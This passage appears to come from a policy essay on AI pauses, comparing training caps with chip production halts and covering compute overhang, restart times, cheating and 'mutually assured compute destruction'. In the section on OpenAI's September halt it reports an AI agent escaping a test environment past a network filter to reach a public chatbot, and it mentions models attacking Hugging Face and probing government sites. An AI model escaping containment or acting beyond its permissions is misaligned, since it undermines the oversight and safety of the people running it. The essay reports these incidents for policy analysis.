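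Chips that pile up during a cap can also shorten the window, even if capabilities don't catch up. A production halt avoids this loss. By the rule Davidson applied to Plan A, threefold annual growth in chips makes an intelligence explosion about 2.2 times faster for each year that a cap delays it. An explosion that would have taken twelve months takes between five and six if it starts a year later. The world gains a year before the explosion and loses about six and a half months during it, which is a bad trade if a month during the explosion is worth more than about 1.8 months before it.

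Two considerations favour the pause. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, then the pause has delayed it, and faster progress afterwards can't fully cancel that delay. This matters more the sooner someone expects dangerous AI. Developers also need time to train and test larger models before they can use up an overhang. If that takes as long as the dangerous stage would have lasted without a pause, little of the valuable time is lost.

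People who raise overhang as an objection claim that this side effect of a pause outweighs its direct effect. That can be true, but showing it requires numbers for a particular proposal. Judging by the numbers above, it could be true of a cap on large runs that starts early and ends abruptly, but it is unlikely to be true of a production halt.

### Restarting under worse conditions

Anton Leicht objects to pauses in *Press Play To Continue*, an essay he wrote just after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill. He thinks AI is developing under unusually lucky conditions that a restart might not reproduce, however quickly progress resumes. There is little compute overhang, because each technical breakthrough has arrived roughly as early as hardware allowed. Several private companies share the frontier, so neither a government nor a monopolist controls it. Liberal democracies control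 most of the supply chain, so their voters can influence the technology through legislation.

Leicht expects that if America stopped alone, chips, money and researchers would eventually gather somewhere else and the same work would continue there, probably outside the reach of democratic governments. A treaty could prevent that, but a single country that refused to join could become a haven for the industry. He thinks Congress would pass the popular domestic part of a pause before an election and leave the treaty for later.

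Each kind of pause threatens a different thing he wants to keep. A training cap would create the compute overhang he is glad to be without. A production halt would avoid the overhang but could ruin the private investors who keep several companies at the frontier. His claim that there is little overhang today is also open to doubt, because the leading companies already have enough chips for much larger runs than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed.

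His concern about who leads after a restart is harder to answer, and it applies most to long pauses in one country. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still called it a "blunder" in November to halt and then resume from a worse position. But he now expects American politicians to slow AI soon, with or without a deal with China, and he fears that without preparation they would simply shut down a company or two. He wants them to have three tools ready: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and a ceiling on how much progress companies may make in a given period. Governments could tighten or loosen all three gradually, without stopping and restarting the industry.

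## Which pause is easier to undo

A training cap is quicker to end than a production halt, because developers already have the chips and only need permission to use them. For the same reason, a cap is easier for one party to break. Governments could switch from a production halt to a training cap more easily than the reverse, because they could let a frozen stock of chips grow later but would struggle to shrink it once it had grown.

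People who call a pause reversible may mean any of these things, and they don't all want the same one. Someone who fears that a pause would outlast its purpose wants it to be easy to end, while someone who fears that a rival would cheat wants it to be hard to end.

### OpenAI's September halt

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, and on 1 October it resumed. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a closed test environment got past a weak network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and any internal use in which the models operated software tools. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers ran as usual.

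OpenAI set a condition for resuming training instead of a date. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its pretraining delay a rough end date in advance. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story that dates the escape to 2 September, reports that OpenAI added safeguards by tightening its security controls and cutting frontier training off from the internet.

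The chips stayed installed throughout the halt, so its length depended on the safeguards, not the hardware. OpenAI did lose some work, because it abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened. It planned a new run with more measures to keep agents within their tasks.

This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first came in July, after its models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. A company can stop and restart training whenever a problem appears, but nobody could close and reopen the chip industry every few weeks.

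A cap set by law would take longer to lift, because a legislature or regulator would have to act, and under a treaty other governments would have to agree. OpenAI was fast partly because nobody else had to approve its new safeguards. After several years, a company would also have promised many of its chips to customers, and its engineers would have no recent practice with very large runs. A regulator might also prefer to raise the limit in steps. But after the decision, the first large run could probably begin within weeks or months.

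### What idle chips cost

An owner who leaves chips idle loses money quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost over $500 million across its lifetime, more than 5% of its total value. The owner could pay at least double the usual American price for electricity and still gain by opening a year sooner. Most of the cost is evidently in the building and equipment, so switching off the chips to save power saves little money.

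If 100 megawatts runs about 75,000 H100s, as assumed for Sanders's bill, that is at least $6,700 per chip for the year. At that rate, the example developer with a million chips would lose about $3.3 billion a year by leaving half of them idle. This is a rough guide, because opening late is not quite the same as stopping partway through a chip's life.

Idle chips also lose value while factories keep producing better ones. Performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so the same computing power costs about a third less a year later. Developers have typically stopped using a chip for frontier training 3.9 years after its release, so a one-year pause in training uses up about a quarter of that time. During a production halt, old chips would keep their value or gain some, since nobody could buy better ones. Their owners would have little financial reason to ask for the halt to end, but chipmakers,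 equipment suppliers and companies short of chips would lobby for it.

A training cap needn't leave chips idle, however. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that two weeks before the September halt, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute. OpenAI could have used at least some of the chips it took off training to serve paying customers, though six days may have been too short to reassign them. Under a longer cap, most of the financial pressure to resume training would come from being unable to develop better products.

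That pressure depends heavily on what competitors do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that shifting attention to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company that stops alone may lose customers to rivals with better models, but if all the leading companies slow down together, they may save money. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that they now have to pay for successive rounds of research while also securing enough computing power for customers. Hsiao adds that public evidence doesn't show that this strain motivated the recent calls to slow down.

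### Restarting the factories

New chips would not be available as soon as governments ended a production ban. Even an undamaged factory has to bring back its staff, get its suppliers working and recalibrate its machines before taking each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps. Other plants then cut up the wafers and package the chips with memory. Data-centre companies still have to install the chips, though the data centres that stood empty during the halt would be ready for them.

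Restoring a damaged factory could take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years. Delivery of the equipment, much of it from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months. Engineers spend the rest of the time installing it and raising the yield, the proportion of chips that work. Restoring a factory that had lost its lithography machines in a fire or an earthquake would take about as long, and repairing lighter damage would take less time.

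Epoch AI estimates that setting up a completely new factory takes four to five years. Construction alone took an average of about two and a half years for American factories between 2010 and 2020, and TSMC expected it to take about three years at its Arizona site. Permits and other preparation can add years. U.S. federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

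The table shows how these delays affect the stock of chips, in multiples of the frozen stock. It assumes that the stock was tripling every year before the halt, that factories return to exactly their old output, and that buyers install chips as soon as factories make them. The six-month restart is illustrative, and the new factory takes four and a half years.

| State of the factories | One year after the decision | Three years | Five years |
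|---|---|---|---|
| Full output at once | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Intact, six months to restart | 1.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Damaged, two years to re-equip | 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Destroyed, new factories needed | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Better chip designs and rising output would increase the later figures but hardly change those for the first year, when a developer released from a training cap would already have all its chips available.

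Governments could shorten some of these delays. Epoch AI notes that xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project that size typically takes two years, and suggests that enough political will and early spending might shorten other schedules too. But a data centre is easier to speed up than a chip factory, because builders can hire more contractors, while every leading chipmaker has to wait for ASML's machines. Epoch AI also assumes in its estimates that ASML is working normally. If a ban had closed ASML too, the company would have to restart before it could supply chipmakers, which would all be ordering at once.

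How governments stop production therefore affects how quickly they can restart it. If factories keep making chips for phones and laptops under inspection, their staff and machines stay in use, and AI chip production could resume fairly soon. Closing whole factories is easier to verify, because satellites can check compliance, but it is probably harder to undo, because the specialists find other work and the machines sit unused.

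### Why nobody can call off a supply shock

Governments can't end a supply shock by repealing a rule. They can pay for repairs and give chipmakers priority for equipment, but they still have to wait for the equipment to arrive and for engineers to get it working. If a war caused the shock, repairs may not begin until the fighting stops. If the shock stopped production of an input that only one company makes, undamaged factories elsewhere would have to wait for that company to resume production.

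Nobody can prolong a supply shock, such as an earthquake that shuts down chip factories. The factories reopen when engineers finish the repairs, whether or not researchers have learned how to make AI safe by then. A government also can't use the end of a shock in negotiations, as it could with a production ban by offering to lift it if a rival accepted inspections.

If a shock destroyed chip factories, governments could turn the halt into a ban by agreeing not to rebuild them. This might be easier than closing working factories, since the jobs and revenue would already be gone. But governments would have to agree before reconstruction went far, and a country whose factories had survived would gain from refusing.

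### Breaking a pause from one side

A company can break a training cap just by giving its chips different work, and OpenAI's restart suggests that this can be hard to see from outside. OpenAI resumed on 1 October and announced it on 23 October. It wasn't hiding the restart and had no duty to disclose it sooner, but a three-week delay would matter if a rival were relying on the halt. Auditors inside the company would notice much earlier, which is why most proposals for a cap include them.

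Breaking a production halt takes longer. A country would have to reopen a factory, which satellites might detect, or build one in secret over four or five years. Few places could attempt it because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, the companies and factories that matter are in the United States, China or countries closely dependent on one of them. A country that cheated would then gain chips gradually. Even if all the world's factories returned to their old output, they would add only about 9% of the frozen stock each month, and one country's factories would add less.

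However, a country can gain an advantage during a production halt without breaking any rule, by moving more of its existing chips into training.

Some agreements collapse quickly. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by Astral Codex Ten's count. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives its own deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6% a year, or 18% over the first three years. By the end of those three years, Plan A would have multiplied the stock of chips more than a hundredfold, so even an early collapse would leave both sides with far more computing power than they had when they signed.

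### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deter a breach. America would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its data centres in Canada, within America's reach, so each country could destroy the other's chips if the other cheated.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They thought such sabotage was relatively easy, and Plan A would deliberately make it easier.

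In his Forethought essay, Davidson bases his doubt that either government would carry out the threat on a comparison with nuclear deterrence. America holds off attacking Russia because Russia would attack back. The same reasoning would protect a country that cheats on the pause, because China would lose its own data centres if it punished an American breach but could keep them if it joined the race.

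The threat is therefore credible only if both governments remain convinced that a fast intelligence explosion is unacceptably dangerous. Davidson points out that presidents change and public support may fade. Carrying out the threat would also destroy more as AI-run industry grew, until, he thinks, it meant destroying most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and Davidson expects the lobbying against such destruction to be far stronger.

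One possible fix Davidson suggests is programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but a mistaken detection could destroy much of the world's computing power with nobody able to stop it. He also suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres, so that it couldn't defend them after cheating.

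The arrangement gets more complicated when a third power catches up. If Europe kept some of its data centres within America's reach and others within China's, neither America nor China could stop a European breach alone. America would have to trust China to destroy the data centres only China could reach, and China and Europe might cheat together.

Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres make attacks more likely. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike can wait during a crisis, but a country whose data centres are exposed has a reason to act before it loses them. Other countries also have a reason to seize or sabotage them. A false alarm could lead to rapid destruction. Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, not just convenient places to put vulnerable data centres.

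Another essay, *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, argues that the AI race already makes a first strike on a rival's AI infrastructure more attractive. It recommends making this infrastructure harder to destroy, which is the opposite of Plan A's approach.

Under Plan A, an attacker should expect to lose its own data centres in return. That would discourage most surprise attacks, but perhaps not one by a country that needs its chips less than its rival does. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China destroys everyone's chips because the American economy depends on them more. It also argues that a dangerous breach could be harder to confirm than a missile launch, which radar can detect. The evidence might be the judgment of a panel of experts who often disagree and can't be sure what they have found. A government might then hesitate after a real breach, or use a doubtful one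 as an excuse.

One of Plan A's authors replied to that essay that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be a significant improvement on the present situation, even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. That may be true in the early years, when the data centres account for less of the economy and losing them would be easier to bear. But mutual vulnerability looks weak as a ten-year guarantee, because carrying out the threat would do more damage over time, just as the growing stock of chips makes a quick response more important.

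### Exchanging one pause for the other

Davidson argues for freezing hardware first because that option is easier to change later. Governments may want to change which inputs a deal limits if they can't make it secure. Nobody yet knows whether each side could reliably destroy the other's chips, whether inspectors could eliminate covert projects, or whether researchers could make models with unreadable reasoning safe, but governments will learn more about all of these over time.

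If policymakers halt chip production and then find that they can't trust models with unreadable reasoning, they could let factories make more chips, so that developers could use larger models that reason in ordinary language. If they instead let the stock of chips grow and then find that they can't detect violations quickly enough, they would have to destroy data centres and chip factories worth enormous sums to get back to a small stock. Davidson thinks people would be very reluctant to do that, and he is surely right.

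He concedes in passing that bringing more compute online "will take a while", and the restart times above allow a rough estimate. If the factories were intact, took six months to restart and then supported threefold annual growth, the stock would be ten times as large about two and a half years after the decision. If they first had to spend two years getting new equipment, it would take about four years. If they only returned to their old output, the same increase would take more than eight years, not counting the restart.

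If the limits on software held, governments could pause further progress while they waited, and they would lose time without becoming less safe. If the limits failed, governments would have only the original stock of chips when they most wanted larger models with readable reasoning. A long wait would also give covert projects more time, and four years is a large part of the decade or more that Plan A estimates such a project would need.

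Governments could preserve the option to expand by paying to keep factories in working order, or by letting them make ordinary chips under inspection. Otherwise, expanding production would get harder every year as equipment deteriorated and specialists left for other work. Davidson's argument fits a production ban much better than a severe supply shock, because after a shock there may be no working factories to reopen.

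Governments could switch from a training cap to a production halt at any time, but the halt wouldn't remove the chips made in the meantime. If the stock had tripled every year for three years, it would be 27 times its original size when the halt began. At the 9% annual failure rate that Meta reported, and without repairs, it would take about 35 years to shrink back to its original size. Buying chips back would be quicker but expensive, since companies were spending about $240 billion a year on them at the late 2025 rate.

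Davidson's argument is strong against Plan A, which would let the stock of chips grow for a decade before anyone knew whether the deal was secure, but weaker against a one-year share cap. If governments switched to a production halt after that year, they would freeze the stock at 2.5 to 3 times its earlier size, but the cap would have slowed research immediately and given them a year to negotiate.
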